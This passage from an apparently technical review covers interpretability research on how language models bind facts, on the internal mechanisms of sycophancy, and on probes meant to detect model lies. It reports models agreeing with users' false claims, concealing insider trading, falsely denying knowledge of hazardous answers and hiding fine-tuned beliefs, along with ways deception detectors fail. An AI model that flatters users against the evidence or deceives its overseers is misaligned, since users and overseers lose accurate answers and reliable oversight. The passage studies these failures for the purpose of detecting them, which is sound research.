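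Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause. Their evidence supports this well for their tasks, but the prompts had fewer than ten tokens. Their perceptron received the whole prompt as one vector of fixed size, with no causal mask, so its success doesn't show that it could bind facts in a long text. StateBench also shows that architecture matters when a model has to combine many changes. Ordinary language resembles the less varied condition in one respect, since "Alice" is nearly always a name and "tall" nearly always a trait. Large models develop binding markers anyway, perhaps because their training data vary so much in other ways.

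### Shortcuts that remain after training

Wu and colleagues followed a similar ability as it developed in a 12-layer transformer. They trained the model on 17-line programs with assignments such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`. The model has to give the value of the variable on the last line, which takes up to four steps back through the program, past irrelevant assignments.

Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model produced digits more or less at random and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised accuracy to 56%. Much later, it learned to follow the assignments, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

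Wu and colleagues used patching to find out how the final model did this. They replaced its vectors with those from a program whose chain started with a different number, and checked where this changed the answer. In most programs, the number moved from line to line along the chain, mainly in layers 6 to 9. But when the answer was on the first line, the number usually moved straight to the end of the program in an early layer. The model had kept its old shortcut and added the general method. A model with nearly perfect accuracy can therefore still use different methods for different questions.

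Transformers can also learn to combine a long series of changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Many of the models used the tournament method from the proofs, and they found no sign that any applied the rearrangements one at a time. Each layer roughly doubled the number of rearrangements that a position had combined, so seven rounds would cover all 100. Linear probes support this, because the length of the sequences for which they could read the right order grew rapidly with layer depth. Patching experiments support it too. After the first rearrangement was changed, restoring the original answer required patching in a stretch of vectors whose length grew exponentially with depth.

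Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a tournament to choose among the rest. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Sometimes two models learned different methods even though only the order of their training data differed. First training pretrained Pythia models on the even-or-odd question made them consistently adopt the second method.

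### Splitting the sentence about food

In "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", each "food" token has to hold only one subject and one verb, so no vector has to keep two subject-verb pairs apart. To answer a question, attention can select the token that carries both "Alice" and "prepares" and retrieve "food" from it. Most models scored almost perfectly on this version of Bogdan and Lindsey's shared-object test.

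The researchers wrote these separate sentences themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model could help itself by restating the original. To write "Alice prepares food", the model has to choose "food" over "drinks" after "Alice prepares", the same choice many models got wrong in the test. Restating might still make the choice easier, because a model that works through the text in order could limit its attention to the first sentence, which has only one object. Researchers could ask models to restate the text before answering and check whether wrong answers follow wrong restatements.

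The proofs about depth don't explain the original failures, because the test has only four facts and no long chain of changes. Tensor products show that one vector can hold both bindings. Training is therefore a more likely explanation than a basic limit of the architecture. Newer models' better scores are consistent with this, although those models may also differ in size and design. Li and Webb's method could test this explanation directly. In their binding task, no token needs two bindings, because each attribute follows its own entity. Training small transformers on shared-object sentences instead, with more or less varied data, would show whether they learn to store both bindings.

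### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models can show that a network is able to learn a mechanism and what encourages it to do so, but not that large language models use the same mechanism. For example, Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained language models solve a similar pattern task with three kinds of attention heads. The small transformers in Li and Webb's experiments developed only the first kind, which identifies the pattern. To apply the pattern, they gradually rotated the stored words in the residual stream so that the output layer could read the right one.

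The difference is larger for state tracking. Li and colleagues' models combined changes through their layers, while Tang and colleagues found no sign of this in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B. Pretraining doesn't prevent a model from learning the method, since some of the models that learned it were pretrained Pythia models. But they learned it from a million sequences of a task that, unlike most text, has no easier solution.

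StateBench examined short Python programs from the CRUXEval benchmark and counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. Many programs had very few such steps, and many others had them almost everywhere. Training on code may therefore put some pressure on models to learn the harder kinds of state tracking.

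## User and assistant viewpoints, and studies of sycophancy

In a conversation, a model has to keep the user's view of a question separate from its own. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user against the evidence or against the model's own assessment. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when the user offers no opinion, but names Sydney when the user says they believe it is Sydney.

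This definition suggests that a sycophantic model represents both the user's view, bound to the user, and its own assessment, and that some process selects between them. Researchers usually treat the answer a model gives when the prompt omits the user's opinion as the model's own assessment. But a model that answers "Canberra" without the user's opinion doesn't necessarily represent that answer when the opinion is included, so experiments have to show whether the model selects between two views at all.

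### Slots in a conversation

Bogdan and Lindsey also ran their multi-slot probe on conversations in which the user and the assistant alternate, describing one character per turn. With five slots, the probe was right 56.8% of the time, about as often as on the lists.

In Qwen3-32B, the current-entity and prior-entity slots worked as they had in the lists, whichever party was speaking. A third slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier, which were the user's on the user's tokens and the assistant's on the assistant's tokens. The probe did not detect a slot that held the same party's characters throughout the conversation.

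The third slot might depend on distance rather than speaker, since in these conversations a speaker's own characters are always an even number of turns back. But no slot specialized this way in the lists with only one speaker, so the speaker probably matters. The extra slots differed between model families, and the clean structure did not hold when one turn described several characters. Only the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared consistently.

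The probe could read characters described by the user for slightly longer than those described by the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may have taught the model to make its replies depend on the user's last message more than the user's messages depend on its replies. In another version, each party described itself in one of its turns ("Me: I wake at dawn without alarms"). The probe read these traits from the same slots and about as accurately as it read other characters' traits, so self-descriptions got no special treatment. However, Qwen didn't write the assistant's self-description, which came from the same pool of texts as the others, so the result is weak evidence about how a model represents its own assessment of a fact.

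Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots like these could hold the facts, the user's beliefs and any beliefs the model is trying to instill in the user. If the user's opinion influenced the assistant's tokens while the assistant claimed to reason independently, that might reveal covert sycophancy. They did not test this idea, and none of their conversations contained a disputed fact or a model giving in to a user. Finding the user's opinion on the assistant's tokens would not be enough to show sycophancy, because a model also has to represent an opinion to disagree with it. Since Qwen does not use its record of the previous character when it answers direct questions, researchers would have to change the opinion at those tokens and check whether the answer changed.

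### The speaker's emotions and the listener's

Another Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), found a similar arrangement for emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's vectors over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

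They then used eight messages where the reply's tone should differ from the user's, such as one from a user who has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The emotions at the end of the user's message barely correlated (.11) with those at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The emotions at the colon correlated at .87 with those in the reply. So the same directions represent the user's emotions on the user's tokens and the tone of the upcoming reply on the assistant's tokens.

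In dialogues where the two speakers' emotions varied independently, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate, nearly orthogonal representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. Like the slots, these representations weren't specific to the assistant. The researchers also looked for a direction that continuously tracks one character's emotion but found no convincing one. When a text about two people with different emotions returned to one of them, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant, much as it retrieves an attribute.

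Word choice alone can explain part of the evidence for emotion directions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with 12 emotions but replaced the model's vectors with averages of static word vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it appears. These averages separated each emotion from the others with a score of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. Decoding an emotion from a story therefore requires little understanding of the story. But static vectors can't explain why "her" activates one friend's emotion in one text and another friend's in the next.

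Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions also affect how often Claude is sycophantic. This doesn't mean that Claude gives in because it mixes up the speakers.

### Agreement with true and false claims

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sycophancy comes from a single, overly strong tendency to agree. It compared three behaviors: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true one (genuine agreement) and flattering the user (sycophantic praise). The study used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model could reliably answer. Among other conditions, the model had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples when the prompt included no user opinion.

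The direction for each behavior came from comparing the average vectors at the end of replies with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about .99 (1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal). The similarity fell to about .6 by layer 20 and .07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 35. The direction for praise had a similarity below .2 with both agreement directions throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

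This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of agreement, but the distinction may have little to do with the user. A reply that agrees with a claim contains a false statement if the claim is false ("18 − 12 = 5") and a true one if it is true, so a model that represents only whether the statement it has just read is true would also separate them. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how the distinction relates to honesty.

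They also steered the model along each direction. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behavior about 23 times as much as any other behavior in Qwen3-30B, 26 times in Qwen3-4B and 7 times in Llama-3.1-8B. But the unsteered model already agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A general push toward agreement would therefore have raised only sycophantic agreement, and a general push toward disagreement would have lowered only genuine agreement. The steering results on these questions can't rule out that a single tendency to agree underlies both.

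A test on 2,451 harder questions from TruthfulQA partly avoids this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim and 5.8% agreed with a true one. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. These are relative drops of about 9% and 3%, so the effect is selective, but much less than it appears from the percentage-point drops. Steering against genuine agreement was more selective, with relative drops of about 16% in genuine agreement and 0.4% in sycophantic agreement.

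### Factual questions and matters of opinion

On a question without a right answer, a model can still be sycophantic by abandoning a neutral position. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared this opinion sycophancy with factual sycophancy. In their conversations, the user either makes a false claim, which the assistant corrects, or states a strong opinion, on which the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back. They collected the model's next replies, had GPT-5 label those in which the model gave in, and trained linear probes on the vector at the end of each reply. The table gives the probes' scores on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

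| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | .98 | .91 |
| Factual | Opinion | .91 | .61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | .93 | .92 |
| Opinion | Factual | .87 | .70 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. Steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of .84 in Gemma and −.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either direction changed the rate of either kind by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59, but using each direction on the other kind changed the rates by only 11 and 19 points.

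With one combined direction, Baez and colleagues could lower Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% while keeping its replies usable. With two separate directions, they could lower these rates further, to 9% and 7%.

Because the probes use the vector at the end of the reply, they may partly detect the reply's wording. If Gemma gives in with similar phrases on facts and opinions while Llama uses different ones, the probes would transfer better in Gemma even if the same process leads both models to give in. Using the vector just before the reply would avoid this problem.

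### Where the user's opinion takes effect

The logit lens applies a model's last step to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a score for each possible answer at each layer. Researchers can use it to find where a user's opinion changes the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used it on models that answer correctly until a user states a wrong opinion. The scores moved toward the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19. The model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, which doesn't fit the idea that it first reaches the correct answer and then switches.

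The logit lens detects only information that is already in the form of an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to look for earlier traces of the user's opinion, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. In one of its questions, the correct answer is "(D) Helium", but the model switches to "(B) Hydrogen" when the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)". For comparison, the paper includes a version in which the user gives no opinion and helium is labeled B. The model also switches to B in that version, because B is now the correct answer.

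The researchers replaced the vector at the last token with the one from the original question, one layer at a time. In the relabeled version, this restored the answer "D" only from layer 17 onward, so the model seems to retrieve its answer there. In the version with the opinion, the effect began at around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

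A few attention heads before layer 17 carried the user's opinion. Linear probes on these "opinion heads" could read the user's answer but read the correct answer poorly. Later heads carried whichever answer the model went on to give. Switching off a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the user's opinion was spread over more heads.

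Chen and colleagues then changed how the user expresses the opinion and measured how closely each early head's effect matched its effect in the original test.

| What the user does | Correlation with the original test | Heads shared among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Names an answer to a question without options | .85 | 8 |
| Names another answer after the model has replied | .73 | 8 |
| Describes an answer ("the lightest and most abundant element...") | .86 | 8 |
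| Asks "Are you sure?" without naming an answer | .27 | 4 |

The third row is evidence against simple copying, because the description shares no words with "hydrogen". In the last row, several of the important heads carry the model's original answer and seem to suppress it. Different mechanisms can therefore be involved in two conversations where the model's replies look equally sycophantic.

These results show that the heads carry the answer the user favors, but not that they mark it as the user's. In every test that named an answer, the user was the one who favored it. If the same heads responded equally to "My brother believes the answer is (B)", they would be carrying the suggested answer without information about who favors it.

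*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a passage, rather than a user's stated opinion, favors a wrong answer. In each of four model families, a few attention heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and a persuasive passage makes them attend to the wrong one. The most important of these heads in Llama-3 is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins. When Sun and colleagues restored only this head's attention pattern, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they restored its whole output.

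The vectors at the options could still be used to distinguish the correct option from the promoted one. This doesn't prove that the models still represent which option is true, because the passage discusses the promoted option, and that alone could make it distinguishable. Better evidence comes from a small correction to how the heads select options, which raised accuracy on new persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points while preserving about 95% of the models' decisions on neutral ones.

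### Whether the model registers the error

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that language models can detect that a user's claim is false and still agree with it. The study covered 12 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differs between prompts where the user's belief is wrong and prompts where it is right, then ranked them again by how much it differs between false and true statements with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

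Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed its accuracy at judging statements (69% to 70%). These heads therefore help keep the model from agreeing with a mistaken user, although it can judge statements without them.

The title is stronger than this evidence supports. Pandey calculated the error signal as an average over 200 pairs of prompts. If Gemma agreed with the user on about 28% of them, the average mostly reflects cases in which it did not agree. The signal might be weak or missing in the cases where it agreed. Calculating the signal separately for those cases would test the claim directly.

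For opinions, the top heads overlapped too, but they wrote in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors. This is compatible with the close match that Baez and colleagues found in Gemma, because their directions represent whether the model gave in to the user. Pandey's factual direction represents whether the user's claim is wrong, which has no equivalent for opinions.

Pandey also compared two versions of one model that differ only in their later training. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false beliefs 39% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3.5%, but the shared heads were largely still there. Removing the sycophancy direction raised the rate by 10.5 percentage points in the older model, to about 50%, and by 27 points in the newer one, to about 30%. Pandey concludes that the training masked the underlying circuit without removing it. But the training must also have changed something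 else, because the newer model would still agree less often than the older one with the direction removed.

### The user as one source among several

Models may follow users for the same reason they follow a textbook quoted in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. They kept the claim the same and varied its source.

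The models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. These results make it unlikely that the models generally confuse who said what.

Whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer also made little difference. This is some evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please the user. However, the prompt specified in both cases that only factual correctness counted, which could have reduced any effect of the audience.

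A less sycophantic model can also be harder to correct, as Claude Opus 5 was in a comparison with Claude Sonnet 5. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 sycophantic replies and estimated, for each weight $w$, how much setting it to zero would raise the loss $\ell$, and so make those replies less likely:

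$$\Delta \ell \approx -w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Researchers protected the weights that mattered most for neutral answers and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, out of billions. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording. The models also became less willing to accept claims from credible sources, including claims that would have corrected a mistake. Their other abilities hardly changed.

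Selecting weights with credible sources instead of users yielded about a third of the same 1,000 weights, while repeating the original selection with different examples yielded 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviors therefore share only part of their mechanism. The intervention had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of their views, which fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise are separate.

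### Telling three kinds of failure apart

A model that gives in might have lost the truth, confused whose view is whose, or failed to act on what it encodes. These explanations make different predictions:

| What goes wrong | What probes should find when the model gives in | What should repair the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The truth is lost | The user's answer but not the correct one | Restoring the correct answer from a run without the opinion |
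| The views are confused | Both answers, but the user's attached to the wrong holder | Changing only the link between an answer and its holder |
| The model doesn't act on what it encodes | Both answers, each with the right holder | Changing only which answer the model selects |

Researchers could compare them using four-option questions where the user favors one wrong answer and a colleague favors another. They would analyze only the cases in which the model answers correctly without the opinions but gives the user's answer when they are included. The probes' training data would also need cases where the user is right, because otherwise a probe could learn to label whatever the user says as false.

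None of the three explanations fully fits the existing results. As the first explanation predicts, the last token doesn't seem to hold the correct answer when the model repeats the user's wrong opinion. But switching off the opinion heads brings the correct answer back, so the model can still retrieve it. This suggests that the opinion redirects retrieval before the model has settled on an answer. If so, the model may never form two complete views and choose between them.

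Confusion between viewpoints has the least support as an explanation for sycophancy. Models can distinguish sources, and they can attribute a false belief to someone else almost as well as a true one. They have trouble mainly when the false belief is the user's. But these results only measure models' answers, and no intervention changed who held a view while keeping everything else the same.

Chen and colleagues' opinion heads would be a good place to try this. Researchers could copy the heads' output from a prompt in which a colleague favors B into one in which the user favors B. If the heads carry only the answer, Llama should be just as likely to answer B as before. The newer models give more weight to users' opinions than to those of neutral third parties. If Llama likewise gives more weight to users' opinions than to colleagues', and the heads also carry whose opinion it is, Llama should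 become less likely to answer B.

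## Studies of deception and false answers

A deceptive speaker tries to change what the listener believes, and so has to keep track of more than a sycophantic model, which repeats what the user already believes. Suppose Alice has hidden the peach in Box 1, Bob thinks it is in Box 2, and Alice tells him it is in Box 3. She has to distinguish where the peach is, where Bob thinks it is, and where she wants him to think it is.

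Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could keep such views apart, but no study has yet shown a model storing Alice's three boxes in separate slots. An experiment could test this by varying the boxes independently and training a probe for each. Researchers have so far studied the simpler questions of whether a model's record of a text stays correct when the model gives false answers, and whether probes can distinguish a model's lies from its honest statements.

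### Reading out whole facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a way to read complete facts, such as *Alice lives in Laos*, from a model's vectors. They used Tulu-2-13B and short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favorite food. The method has three steps:

1. Four linear *domain probes* look for names, countries, jobs and foods. At each token, a probe either picks a value, such as "Laos", or reports that there is none.
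2. A *binding subspace*, a small set of directions, shows which tokens belong together. Along these directions, the vector at "Laos" resembles the one at "Alice" more than the one at "Bob".
3. For each country, job and food found, a lookup picks the name whose vector is most similar in the binding subspace.

To find this subspace, the researchers first erased the difference between the two people's binding markers, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small vector $x$ at the first name and $y$ at the first country, and subtracted the same vectors at the second name and country. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the right answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if the model matches $x$ with $y$. The matrix of second derivatives

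$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$$

measures how strongly each direction at a name interacts with each direction at an attribute. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. If $U$ contains these directions and $S$ their strengths, the similarity of the vectors at tokens $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(h_s,h_t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

Swapping two names' vectors along these 50 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers, so the model uses these directions when it answers ordinary questions.

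The researchers then used two methods to make the model answer wrongly. They either put "Always answer the opposite" before the text or fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table compares the true facts with those in the model's answers and with those in the probes' output. Each score is the number of facts that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either.

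| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 1.00 | .99 |
| The same, with the instruction | .49 | .99 |
| English stories | .98 | .90 |
| The same, with the instruction | .48 | .90 |
| Spanish stories | .78 | .78 |
| The same, with the instruction | .51 | .76 |
| Spanish stories, fine-tuned model | .00 | .68 |

Each text contains six facts, so a score of .68 means that the probes got about five of them right. With random directions in place of the binding subspace, the score was about .33. The fine-tuned model had stored most of the facts correctly, although it almost never reported them. However, the probes recovered all six facts from only 55% of the English stories, 26% of the Spanish ones and 9% of the Spanish ones in the fine-tuned model.

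These probes read the tokens of the story, which come before the question. The results show that the model stored the facts correctly while reading, but not that it represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. A model can also follow the instruction to answer the opposite without tracking anyone's beliefs, so this is at most a simple behavior related to deception.

Sometimes the stored facts are wrong too. In the texts about a nurse and a CEO, gender stereotypes biased the binding subspace, though less than they biased the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model binds a gender to a person and how it answers. Their method also has trouble with three people, because the similarity score doesn't clearly separate the second from the third. Dai and colleagues later used the nurse and CEO texts to test their own method.

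### Probes trained on instructed lies

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity to achieve some outcome. Most detectors are built to detect lying, which is easier to label. By the usual definition, a model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false, and researchers take its beliefs to be whatever it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. This definition covers only one of the distinctions Alice needs, between what is true and what she says.

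Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known lie probe in 2025. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reuse its training design in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. In their example, a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant. The user asks for a fact, and the researchers write the start of a true reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe uses only the model's vectors for these words. The words are the same in both versions, so any difference in the vectors must come from the system prompt. The researchers hope this difference reflects an intention to finish the sentence falsely.

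Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies in conversations unrelated to deception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the released code that sets the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

Kretschmar and colleagues introduced a harder test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open-weight models. In one dataset, a model conceals insider trading, and in another, it denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did little better than guessing when their threshold was set to flag 1% of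 ordinary replies.

The false denials show several ways a probe can go wrong. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 20 of 80 and scored 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40, which scored 0.936. But it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, because the lies all scored lower than the highest-scoring ordinary replies.

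The score of 0.936 is also only slightly higher than the 0.916 achieved by a rule that checks whether a reply denies knowing the answer, without looking inside the model. The rule works because 125 of the 139 lies contain this denial, while most of the honest replies don't. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all of them consisting of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

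For this test, the researchers built a *knowledge direction*. They wrote the same denials after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the two groups' average vectors. The direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. It also beat nearly all random directions in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies to test. This is moderate evidence that a false denial differs internally from an honest one. However, the lies and honest denials follow different questions, so the direction may partly detect the topic.

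### From one kind of lie to another

Probes often do well on the kind of lie they were trained on and poorly on others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the average AUROC was 0.99 on the same kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. More training data lowered the score on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, possibly because the extra examples teach the probe more about the particular system prompt that asked for the lies.

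One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) did this for 16 kinds in Gemma 2 9B. Only eight of the probes ranked among the three best at detecting the kind they were trained on. Many probes worked on several kinds, perhaps because of a shared signal of deceptive intent.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for such shared signals in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lies. In the first, the model changes its answer to agree with a user. In the second, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers count a true statement as the lie because it violates the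 request.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so at least one direction works for all of them, even though training on a single dataset didn't find it. But that direction can't simply represent truth, because in one of the datasets the true statements are the ones labeled as lies.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from the probes' weights. Two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ can point in rather different directions and still rank replies alike, because the model's vectors hardly vary along most of their 8,192 dimensions. The researchers therefore weighted each direction by how much the test vectors vary along it, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

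$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Transfer from lies requested in a prompt to lies learned in training is also poor. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's diary entry into French, and it refers to the user as female in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender.

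Detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers identified lies requested in a prompt with a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest replies). Their median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 fine-tuned models. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

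Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, so the drop doesn't mean that probes get worse as models improve. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) saw a similar trend among smaller models in *Caught in the Act*. Their probes for deceptive arguments did no better than guessing in models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70% to 80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion.

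### Lying or playing a role

A probe can also succeed by detecting the instruction to deceive, or the character the model is playing. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the game.

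von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered about 100 questions per character, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then put both answers after the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt.

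They also tested whether probes can distinguish honesty from obedience. In one example, the model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this formatting rule, while the incorrect answer, "[11]", follows it. The table gives AUROC scores for five of the ten probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
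|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | .862 | .438 | .170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest (Goldowsky-Dill) | .941 | .819 | .393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | .901 | .328 | .141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | .906 | .901 | .032 |
| Simple facts, including ones the prompt says to get wrong (new) | .980 | .976 | 1.000 |

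The first four probes mostly classified the disobedient but correct answer as the lie. The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training data included prompts that require a wrong answer, which separates truth from obedience. Its score of .976 on the characters' answers is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other confusions probably remain, though. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only .171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

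A flat-earther's answer may not count as a lie. Smith and colleagues argue that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to make anyone believe something false, and that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes instead of making it lie. They contrast an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of how the opponent will react. To find out which of these a model resembles, researchers would have to change what the listener knows and see whether the model changes its answer.

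Von Klinski and colleagues reply that users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it, so they define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is sensible for catching misinformation, but a probe that detects such lies doesn't show that the model is trying to deceive. Cooney and colleagues try to establish what the model believes by checking its written reasoning. They point out that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something already requires a kind of lie detector.

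### Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

Most of these probes learned from isolated statements or short exchanges. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that what such a probe detects can reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They trained a linear probe on the vector at the answer to predict whether it was factually correct. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin over a set of questions is

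$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer to one question scores 3 and the wrong answer −1. The margin is 4. If the scores later change to −2 and 1, the margin is −3, and the probe now takes the wrong answer for the factual one.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers. The margin became negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to its training data and used the improved probe from then on.

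They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras and only from 99% to 95% on general ones. A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the correct answers to questions on that topic are more debatable.

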